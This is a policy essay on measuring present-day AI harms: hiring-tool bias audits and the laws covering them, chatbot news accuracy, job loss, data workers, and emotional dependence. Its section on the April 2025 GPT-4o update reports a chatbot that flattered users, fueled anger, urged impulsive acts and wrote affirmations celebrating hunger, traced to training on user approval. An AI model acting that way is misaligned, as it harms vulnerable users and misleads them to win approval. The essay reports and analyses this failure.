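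Tests that change only the name on a job application give different results for newer models than for older ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models as hiring screeners, giving each more than 24,000 paired applications. OpenAI's 2023 model favored applicants with names typical of White Americans by 2.12 percentage points. A 2024 model favored names typical of Black Americans by 0.61 points, and a 2026 model showed no gap. On gender, GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onward either favored women or treated both alike.

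The paper suggests that developers' later training first overcorrected for bias in the data and then became more accurate. That is a hypothesis, since the models also differ in size and training data. The results do show that an audit goes out of date quickly, and that a tester who looks only for bias against women could miss a bias in their favor. The race test used names, so the 2026 result doesn't show how that model would treat a cover letter in African American English.

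Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs through a tool that sends 300 of the men and 210 of the women to a recruiter. The selection rates are 30 percent for men and 21 percent for women, a ratio of 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a hiring method has an adverse impact on a group. The tool would have to select at least 240 women to reach 0.80. A low ratio doesn't prove that the employer broke the law, because the employer may be able to justify the method.

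Suppose the men and women are equally qualified, but the model behind the tool scores women slightly lower. If each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, an average gap of 0.28 standard deviations is enough to produce those selection rates. A paired test would measure that gap accurately. The table shows how the gap would affect applicants if the employer set a different cutoff.

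| Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 49 percent | 0.81 | Meets it |
| 30 percent | 21 percent | 0.70 | Falls short |
| 10 percent | 6 percent | 0.59 | Falls short |

The model is equally biased in every row, but the ratio depends heavily on how selective the employer is, which a tester who has only the model can't know. The ratios implied by the gaps in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* also depend on selectivity. If a screener selected 30 percent of White applicants, a gap of 2.12 points would produce a ratio of 0.93. If it selected 10 percent, the ratio would be 0.79.

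A paired test can also miss adverse impact. Suppose a model marks down anyone who has been out of work for two years. It treats a man and a woman with the same résumé gap identically, so the paired test finds no difference. But if a larger share of female applicants than male applicants have taken time off to raise children, the model will reject a larger share of the women. This would show up only in the employer's records of real applicants.

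A test can also find a gap that would not arise in use, for example because a tool deletes names before the model reads the résumé. Reuel and colleagues accept that bias depends on how people use a model and is hard to assess fully without that context. They still include bias among the things to evaluate in the model, because the model's associations are a useful guide to what may go wrong later. If a paired test finds a gap across many occupations and versions of the instructions, any company that passes names to the model has good reason to check its own selection rates. If the test finds no gap, that result applies only to the cues, jobs and languages tested.

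### Information harms

A chatbot's answers about the news are easier to test, because the answer itself reaches the person it may mislead. One of the largest such tests is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 common questions to the free versions of four AI assistants in late May and early June 2025. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. Journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any slant that an assistant had wrongly attributed to the broadcaster.

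They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, and included citations that did not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems affected 20 percent of answers, and missing context affected 14 percent.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 percent | 72 percent |
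| Copilot | 37 percent | 15 percent |
| ChatGPT | 36 percent | 24 percent |
| Perplexity | 30 percent | 15 percent |

News stories often oversimplify the 45 percent by treating it as an error rate, when a factually correct answer could still have a significant problem because its links were wrong. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34 percent. The figure also depends on which questions were asked. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant problems in 48 percent of answers about whether President Trump was starting a trade war, but in 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

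The share of the BBC's answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in an earlier BBC round to 37 percent in the 2025 study. That study was still the one being cited in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Other organizations have tested newer versions, but their results depend a good deal on the method.

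In May 2026, the company Forum AI published *Introducing NewsBench*, a study of 12,542 answers from four chatbots. It reports at least one factual error in about 9 percent of ChatGPT's answers, 25 percent of Gemini's, 41 percent of Claude's and 43 percent of Grok's. AI judges graded the answers, after Forum AI had adjusted the judges until they agreed with its experts 86 percent of the time. The exact rates may therefore be off, but probably not by enough to explain the difference between ChatGPT and Grok. On elections, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90 percent of answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36 percent contained a factual error. The first figure is much higher because an answer could fail in any of three ways.

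The fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable, and that none repeated the main false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A test that asks each question only once would miss changes in the answers from day to day.

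A chatbot's failure rate also needs a comparison with other sources, since people who don't ask a chatbot will look elsewhere. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

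All four studies tested products that anyone can use, so outsiders could run them without an invitation, but the results reflect the search tools and instructions around a model as well as the model itself. Testing a chatbot's answers doesn't measure what users end up believing. AISI tried to measure this in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* Around the 2024 general election, it surveyed 2,499 British adults and estimated that 13 percent of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. It then ran randomized trials in which 2,858 people rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, researched two of the subjects with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again.

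Both groups became better informed by almost exactly the same amount. This held for all four subjects, even when the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more persuasive. The trials used a few models, short sessions and participants from one country, so they can't rule out harm from longer use. But they show why a 45 percent problem rate doesn't mean that 45 percent of users were misled. People may ignore the faulty part of an answer, or learn enough from the rest to end up better informed overall.

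The study also shows, contrary to the usual picture of AISI, that government testers of frontier models can study an information harm. AISI published the results in 2025, the year ministers narrowed its work to security. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) presents unreliable answers before elections as a possible danger to democracy. Having 2,858 volunteers mattered more to the study than early access to a model.

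Accurate answers can do harm too. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. Someone could have a chatbot summarize real news stories correctly and then add misleading context, and no test of the chatbot's accuracy would detect the problem. A good summary can also keep readers from visiting the newspaper that paid for the reporting. According to the EBU report, the *Financial Times* had lost 25 to 30 percent of its traffic from search. Measuring such damage requires publishers' records and a way to separate the effect of AI from other causes.

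### Jobs and pay

A capability test can measure whether a model can fix a software bug or answer a customer's complaint, but not how many programmers or call-center workers will lose their jobs, because that depends on what employers and customers do next. Suppose a model can resolve 40 percent of the questions that reach a call center with 100 staff. With the same test score, the owner might dismiss 40 people, keep everyone and answer the phone faster, or find that customers ask more questions once help is quick.

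Weidinger and colleagues therefore put effects on the labor market in the systemic layer. They note that researchers can forecast these effects before a model's release. Capability tests help with such forecasts because they can help identify occupations with many tasks that the model could do. Researchers need other records to find out what happened after the release. A developer's usage logs can show which tasks people give to a model and whether they want it to do the whole task or only part of it, and payroll records can show who is still employed.

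In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first released in August 2025, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen combined the two kinds of evidence. They used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to compare occupations by how much of the work AI could do. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where records of how people use Claude suggested that AI was replacing work rather than assisting with it.

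The study can't prove that AI caused the whole decline. Interest rates rose in the same period, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The economists controlled for anything that affected a whole firm, which rules out some of these explanations, but a firm might have had other reasons to stop hiring junior programmers. The first version's data also end in mid-2025, before the release of today's models. Even so, the study is far better evidence about job loss than any model test could provide, and the economists didn't need access to an unreleased model.

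Such a study describes the combined effect of many companies' models, so it produces no result that a single developer could put in a system card. For harms inside a single workplace, such as software that sets a punishing pace of work, the best evidence would come from the employer's records and the workers.

### The people who label the data

Unlike job loss, harm to data workers happens while a company is building the model, and it leaves no trace in the model's answers. Reuel and colleagues conclude that only developers can report with authority on the labor behind content moderation. Few developers do so. Disclosure could cover the number of workers, their countries, their pay, and how much violent or sexual material they have to read. But a developer that hires through contractors may not know all of this and has little reason to publish embarrassing information, so someone would also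 have to check the disclosures.

Labor inspectors do this kind of checking in other industries by visiting workplaces and comparing wage records with what workers tell them. Weidinger and colleagues likewise suggest surveys and interviews on how exposure to harmful output affects the people who label it. These methods require legal powers or workers' trust, and often someone who speaks the workers' language. A virologist or security researcher with early access to a model has no advantage in this work.

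### What each kind of evidence can settle

Most of these harms involve several questions, and testing a model can answer some of them. The table groups the questions by the evidence needed to answer them and includes cyberattacks for comparison.

| Harm | A model test can detect | Company records are needed to learn | Study of society is needed to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in hiring | Whether scores change with a name or dialect | Selection rates for real applicants | Whether the same people lose out at many employers |
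| False or misleading information | Wrong facts, bad citations and outdated answers | How many users receive them | What people believe and whether they trust the news |
| Job loss | Which tasks a model can do | Which tasks users hand over to it | Employment and pay |
| Poor conditions for data workers | Nothing | Pay, hours and exposure to disturbing material | How the work affects their health and later lives |
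| Cyberattacks | Whether a model can break into a test network | How often users try, and whether safeguards stop them | How well organizations defend themselves |

The developer doesn't hold all the records in the middle column. Employers hold the selection rates, and contractors may hold the pay records. Where the developer does have the data, outsiders have to estimate it. Yu and colleagues tried to convert a benchmark's failure rate into a financial liability by estimating how often people make risky requests and how much each failure would cost. Their estimate was roughly $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform. A developer could count the risky requests in its own logs instead of estimating how common they are.

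Discrimination and false information deserve more of model testers' time than labor harms do. A paired test of names and dialects would add little to the cost of an invited evaluation, and it could warn companies about a bias before they build products on the model. A test for job loss would produce at best a forecast, and no test of the model would detect harms to data workers. A system card that listed labor among the subjects of its model tests would give readers the false impression that someone had checked for these harms.

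## Whether other regimes do the testing

How much time model testers should spend on discrimination depends on who else is testing for it. The EU code and the British government both left that testing largely to other laws or programs. Whether that works depends on four things: whether a law applies to the model or only to particular uses, whether it requires testing for bias, whether an outsider must do the testing, and whether anyone has enforced it. The table gives the position in December 2026.

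| Law | What it applies to | Bias test required? | By an outsider? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Listed uses, such as hiring | Yes | Not for hiring tools | Starts in December 2027 for most listed uses |
| EU data protection law | Use of personal data, and some models | No, but risky uses need an impact assessment | No | In force since 2018, but unsettled for models |
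| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines, now including ChatGPT | No, but a broader risk assessment is | An outsider audits compliance | ChatGPT has until January 2027 |
| UK Equality Act | Decisions by employers and service providers | No | No | Mostly individual claims |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion tools | Yes, for sex and race | Yes | Weak since July 2023 |
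| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Automated tools in important decisions | No | No | Starts in January 2027 |
| US Title VII | Employers' practices | No | No | Private lawsuits, with less federal enforcement |

Local Law 144 is the only one that makes an outsider measure bias, and it covers employers in one city.

### Europe's high-risk rules

The AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems is the part of European law that applies most directly to a biased hiring tool. It covers AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, among other areas. Companies that make such systems must manage risks to fundamental rights and check whether biases in their data could lead to discrimination. These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

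The EU postponed these duties through a set of amendments known as the digital omnibus. The amendments took effect on July 27, six days before the deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties for the uses above now start on December 2, 2027, according to an article in the National Law Review. The deadline for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery is now August 2028.

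Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay is meant to give companies the technical standards and guidelines before they have to comply. But the delay also means that, for another year, the maker of a résumé-ranking tool has no duty under these rules to test it. Ordinary discrimination and data protection law still applies.

The rules won't bring in many outside testers even then. The Act lets the maker of a hiring tool certify its own compliance.

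They will also reach the underlying model only in part. CDT points out that the duty to check data for bias falls on the maker of the high-risk system. A small company that builds a hiring tool on another company's model has to examine its own data, but the bias may come from training data that only the model's developer holds. The Act separately requires public authorities and certain private services to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it, but this duty leaves out most employers.

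The small company could ask the developer what it knows. Under the third draft of the EU code, developers had to record how they looked for bias in their training data but didn't have to show that record to companies building on the model. CDT concluded that the whole burden of finding and reducing such risks would fall on those companies.

A company can still respond to a bias it cannot trace by running a paired test on the finished tool, deleting names from résumés or switching to another model. CDT's point about information is stronger, because a company that hears nothing from the developer may delete the names and never check whether the model also marks down applicants for their dialect.

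The omnibus made it easier to test AI tools for bias. To check whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently, a tester usually needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which is especially sensitive information under data protection law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments widen the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. The amendments allow more of this testing but do not require external testing.

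### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of information about identifiable people, which includes the résumés an employer runs through a hiring tool. If the use is risky enough, the employer must write a data protection impact assessment. The employer carries out this assessment itself and can consider discrimination without measuring any group's selection rate.

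It is less clear when the law applies to a model. In a 2024 opinion that CDT describes, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said those regulators must decide case by case whether a trained model is anonymous. If it is, the model itself falls outside the law. The Board suggested ways to make a model anonymous but left developers to judge which they needed.

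Whether a model is anonymous matters a great deal for privacy but less for discrimination. A model can score women's résumés lower without storing facts about any particular woman. Making it anonymous would protect the people in its training data but might not help the applicants.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

When CDT wrote its analysis in March 2025, the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act seemed unlikely to apply to chatbots. Those duties apply only to very large online platforms and search engines, so they would cover a model's developer only if it also ran one of those services.

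On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* calls it the first generative AI service in the law's top tier. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors and users' well-being, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Several of these are among the harms that critics want outsiders to examine.

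It is unsettled how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations involve no web search. The two lawyers think the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI also has to assess, but the Commission has yet to decide. If it doesn't count, the assessment may not cover a recruiter who pastes five résumés into ChatGPT and asks for a ranking. A hiring tool that another company builds on OpenAI's model seems even less likely to be covered.

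The law will require OpenAI to undergo independent audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that these audits check "compliance" with the law's requirements. An auditor could conclude, without running a bias test, that OpenAI had properly assessed the risk of discrimination.

The second way may prove more useful because it could give researchers information about how people use chatbots, which uninvited testers have lacked. Approved researchers can request OpenAI's internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers have a right to data that is already public. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites, which it could not find out by testing a model.

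The first risk reports from other large platforms are a reason for caution. CDT cites an early analysis which found that the reports focused more on what users post than on the design of the platforms' services, including their algorithms. A similar report on ChatGPT would miss most of the subject, because the chatbot itself writes the answers.

### British grants and audits

The UK government assigned work on bias to two programs, the Fairness Innovation Challenge and AI assurance, but neither Kyle's February 2025 letter nor the statement UK Parliament published gives any results from them.

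The Challenge was a grant competition that funded four projects in 2024. Three dealt with bias in résumé screening, fairness in higher education, and a hospital system that predicts cardiac arrests. The fourth was a toolkit to help smaller financial firms check language models for fairness. The toolkit comes closest to testing frontier models, but it was for firms that use such models. None of the projects involved outsiders testing a frontier model before its release, and a grant gives its holder no right of access to an unreleased model.

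The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, did examine products when it audited companies that supply AI recruitment tools, with their consent. It reported in November 2024 that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that others guessed a candidate's gender or ethnicity from a name. It made almost 300 recommendations. The audits show that a regulator can find problems that a test of the underlying model would miss, because a filter in the recruiter's software isn't part of the model. But they came before Kyle's statement, so they aren't evidence that anyone took on extra work when the AI Security Institute excluded bias from its work.

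British equality law lets a rejected applicant bring a claim and gives the Equality and Human Rights Commission powers to investigate, but it doesn't require a private employer to test its software before using it.

### New York City's bias audits

The most direct approach is New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor review the tools every year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates about the tools.

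*Null Compliance* (2024) was an early check on how well this worked. About five months after the law took effect, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 percent).

That doesn't mean 95 percent broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could buy the same résumé scorer, and only one would need an audit because it gave the score more weight than any other factor. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to publish that decision. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that the law doesn't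 apply, or uses no such tool. The study calls this "null compliance".

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, which *Null Compliance* puts at $547,500 a year in theory. An audit that reveals bias could help applicants win much more than that in court. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers' suggestion that company lawyers may consider breaking the audit law less risky than supplying such evidence.

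In the students' sample of published audits, 96 percent of the impact ratios were above 0.80, the minimum under the four-fifths rule. This figure is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because employers with bad results had the most reason to keep them off their websites.

### What the audits measure

For a later study, *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every public audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, more than the earlier study had. The audits covered about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98 percent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, although not all such software falls under the law.

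Many applicants don't state their sex or race, which can change an audit's result. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women pass a screening tool, giving an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 200 applicants didn't state their sex, and 40 of them passed. If all 200 were women, the true ratio would be 0.77, below the four-fifths (0.80) mark. Gerchick and colleagues found that most audits reported acceptable ratios, but that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.80.

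For tools that give scores, the auditor must compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview half their applicants. The model discussed earlier scores women 0.28 standard deviations below equally qualified men. With equal numbers of men and women, about 56 percent of the men and 44 percent of the women would score above the median, a ratio of almost exactly 0.80. If an employer selected only 10 percent of the men, the same gap would produce a ratio of 0.59, as in the earlier table. The tool would therefore appear borderline in the audit even though its effect on that employer's applicants was far worse.

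Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.59 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply. The audits cover sex and race but not age or disability.

The audits also don't examine the model underlying the tool. The city can regulate local employers but has little power over software companies based elsewhere, so the law puts its duties on employers. *Null Compliance* notes that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings. If the vendor built the tool on a frontier model, both the employer and the vendor stand between the auditor and the company that trained the model.

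New York State's Comptroller then examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The city's consumer and worker protection department waited for complaints, but 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

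The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. So enforcement may have improved since, but employers would still decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

### Colorado drops its testing requirements

Colorado's legislature passed a broader law in 2024 covering AI in decisions about jobs, health care, education and housing. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care, and it called for annual impact assessments.

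Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, and the US Justice Department intervened in the case, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law will take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

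The new law requires companies to disclose and document automated tools that materially influence important decisions, and it gives consumers some rights. It drops the duty of care and the annual assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. A rejected applicant in Colorado may therefore learn more about the software that screened the application, but the law doesn't require anyone to check whether the software was fair.

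### The federal retreat from disparate impact

American law recognizes two kinds of employment discrimination, intentional discrimination and disparate impact. Disparate impact occurs when a practice screens out more of one group than another without a good enough business reason, whatever the employer intended. Biased software usually produces disparate impact, since the employer may not know that the bias exists.

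The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims. In September 2025 it told its field offices to close all investigations of such complaints by the end of the month, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). It also withdrew guidance on AI tools and disability, and cut the jobs of many statisticians and labor economists, whom an agency would need to prove a case about a hiring algorithm.

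The Justice Department went further in an opinion on June 9, 2026, calling the EEOC's rules unconstitutional to the extent that they allow liability for disparate effects alone, without regard to the employer's likely intent (HR Law Watch, *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*, 2026). The EEOC also plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule and to end the annual workforce report from which Local Law 144 takes its categories of sex and race. The law firm Ogletree stresses that these plans have not changed the law.

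Title VII still covers disparate impact. According to a second article in the National Law Review, the legal framework "has not been repealed, and an agency cannot repeal it". Applicants can still sue, but they now have to gather more of the evidence without federal help. Federal agencies declared in 2023 that their powers cover automated systems, but this gives applicants little protection if the EEOC decides not to use those powers.

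### The lawsuit against Workday

The best-known private case, *Mobley v. Workday*, shows how slowly this route can work. In the case, which began in 2023, job applicants accuse Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people with age claims to join together, and more than 15,000 have done so. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims against the company.

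Workday asked the court on November 10 to break up that group and to reject nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says two companies built the three disputed features, using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to set them up. It also argues there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age group.

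These arguments may fail, but they show a real difficulty with leaving discrimination to the courts. An applicant sees only a rejection, but to sue over a tool must establish that it was used and affected the result. The employer and the vendor can each blame the other. It would be even harder to hold the developer of a general-purpose model inside the tool liable.

A hearing on the nationwide classes is due in March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). A trial could reveal selection rates that no outside tester has seen, though the software versions at issue will be several years old by then.

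### Repair the laws or widen the model tests?

People who favor dividing the work can accept most of this record and still argue that if New York's enforcement department overlooks violations, the city should fix the department. They can add that an AI institute that tested models for bias couldn't compensate a rejected applicant, and that its work might give officials an excuse to leave the department as it is.

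They are right about enforcement. Answering complaints and following a workbook cost little compared with hiring specialists for an AI institute. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend several inexpensive improvements to the audits, such as a central archive and a standard format. Model testers could not replace this work, because only employers have the selection rates.

The answer is weaker where a law was not written to cover the model itself. Even perfect enforcement of Local Law 144 would not give an auditor access to the training data, and Europe's high-risk rules will leave a hiring company to look for biases that the model's developer may already have found. A vendor can also replace the underlying model a week after the annual audit. Fixing these laws would mean requiring the developer to test the model or share what it knows, so the work would return to the people who have access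 before release.

The obstacle at the federal level is political. The EEOC ordered its staff to close its disparate-impact cases, and advice to repair the agency has little effect while the administration wants it to do less. Handing the work to the federal AI institute wouldn't avoid the problem, because the same administration has shifted that institute's focus to national security. States, European regulators and private testers have more room to act.

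In the ten-week example, the institute could ignore discrimination on the assumption that other bodies would prevent four-fifths of it. No evidence from these regimes supports that assumption. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. Even if the other bodies prevented half, the institute should spend two of the ten weeks testing for discrimination. The figures are invented, but they show that other bodies' poor record can justify some testing without moving most of an institute's staff off weapons and cyberattacks.

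Two weeks would be enough to run paired tests across many occupations, varying dialect and gaps in employment as well as names. The institute could publish which cues changed a model's scores. An auditor in New York would then know what to look for in an employer's records, and a small European company would know what to test before selling a hiring tool.

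## Manipulation and emotional dependence: a harm that fell between the regimes

Decades-old discrimination law already covers biased hiring tools, so the dispute over them is largely about whether anyone enforces it. No comparable body of law covered emotional dependence on a chatbot. When an update made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025, no American regulator had clear responsibility for the problem, and invited testers of frontier models were mostly looking for other dangers. The flattery came from the model itself and affected users immediately, which makes it an awkward case for people who would leave present-day harms to other regimes.

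### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI regularly updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, to adjust its personality and make it more helpful. On April 24 and 25, it released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them.

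The cause was in how OpenAI trained the model. It scores a model's answers on several measures, then adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that score well. For this update, it added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main measure, which had limited flattery. OpenAI had first explained that it "focused too much on short-term feedback", a statement reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

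OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it. Automated tests of its abilities and behavior generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, although the company also tested answers about suicide and health. A small number of ordinary users tried the new version and seemed to like it. In-house experts also talked to the model, and some reported that it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy.

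None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had people researching emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Managers therefore had to weigh good test results against a few experts' unease, and they released the update, which OpenAI later described as "the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, and that night the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

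The usual safety tests were poorly suited to catching this harm because they are designed around a user who wants to misuse the model, and here nobody did. The trial with ordinary users may even have made the update look better, since people tend to enjoy flattery. This supports the critics' argument that the definition of safety affects which harms testers notice.

It is less clear that external testers would have prevented the release. OpenAI brings them in for frontier models and risky new products, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle, so it might not have invited any. Even if they had tested the update, they might have had only a vague sense that something was wrong, as the in-house experts did. A measured increase in flattery would have been harder to dismiss, especially if the testers could publish it.

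OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a release. Outsiders can check whether later models flatter users less, but they can't check how OpenAI's managers weigh the test results.

### How many users show signs of distress

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentage of users who show signs of serious distress or unusual attachment. Mr Branding's *OpenAI Sharpens Its Safety Rules As Users Lean Emotionally On ChatGPT* (2025) put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million. The table uses that figure to convert OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people.

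| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07 percent | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 percent | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 percent | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to about 3 million.

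These numbers are uncertain because the conversations are rare. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 ordinary users for psychosis or mania, it would flag 400,000 people by mistake, which is most of the 560,000 in the table. It could also miss people whose illness doesn't show in ways the system recognizes. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

The figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of the people counted would have been ill or suicidal without it, and a good answer may have led some of them to seek help. OpenAI could learn more about cause and effect from its own records, for example by comparing conversations from the four days the flattering update was live with those from the week before.

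An outsider can't repeat the count without those records. Courts and investigators may be able to demand some of them. In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general asked OpenAI for documents about its activities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*). In Europe, ChatGPT's new status under the Digital Services Act should let approved researchers request internal data.

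OpenAI also reported that, on an automated test of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the August version. Clinicians who graded responses on the same subject found 42 percent fewer undesirable ones than with GPT-4o, which means more than half remained. The two results don't contradict each other, because they have different baselines. Experts agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time about which responses were acceptable.

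More than 170 clinicians from outside OpenAI's usual safety teams took part in this work, so the company does seek outside expertise on a present-day harm. But OpenAI ran the project and published the results itself. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

### Mass persuasion is a different problem

Manipulation can also mean changing the opinions of large numbers of people, which researchers find easier to study in experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest such study. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, worked at AISI.

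In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which researchers had instructed to argue for a particular position. Each participant rated a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. The statements covered 707 issues.

The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with a control group. In one experiment, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

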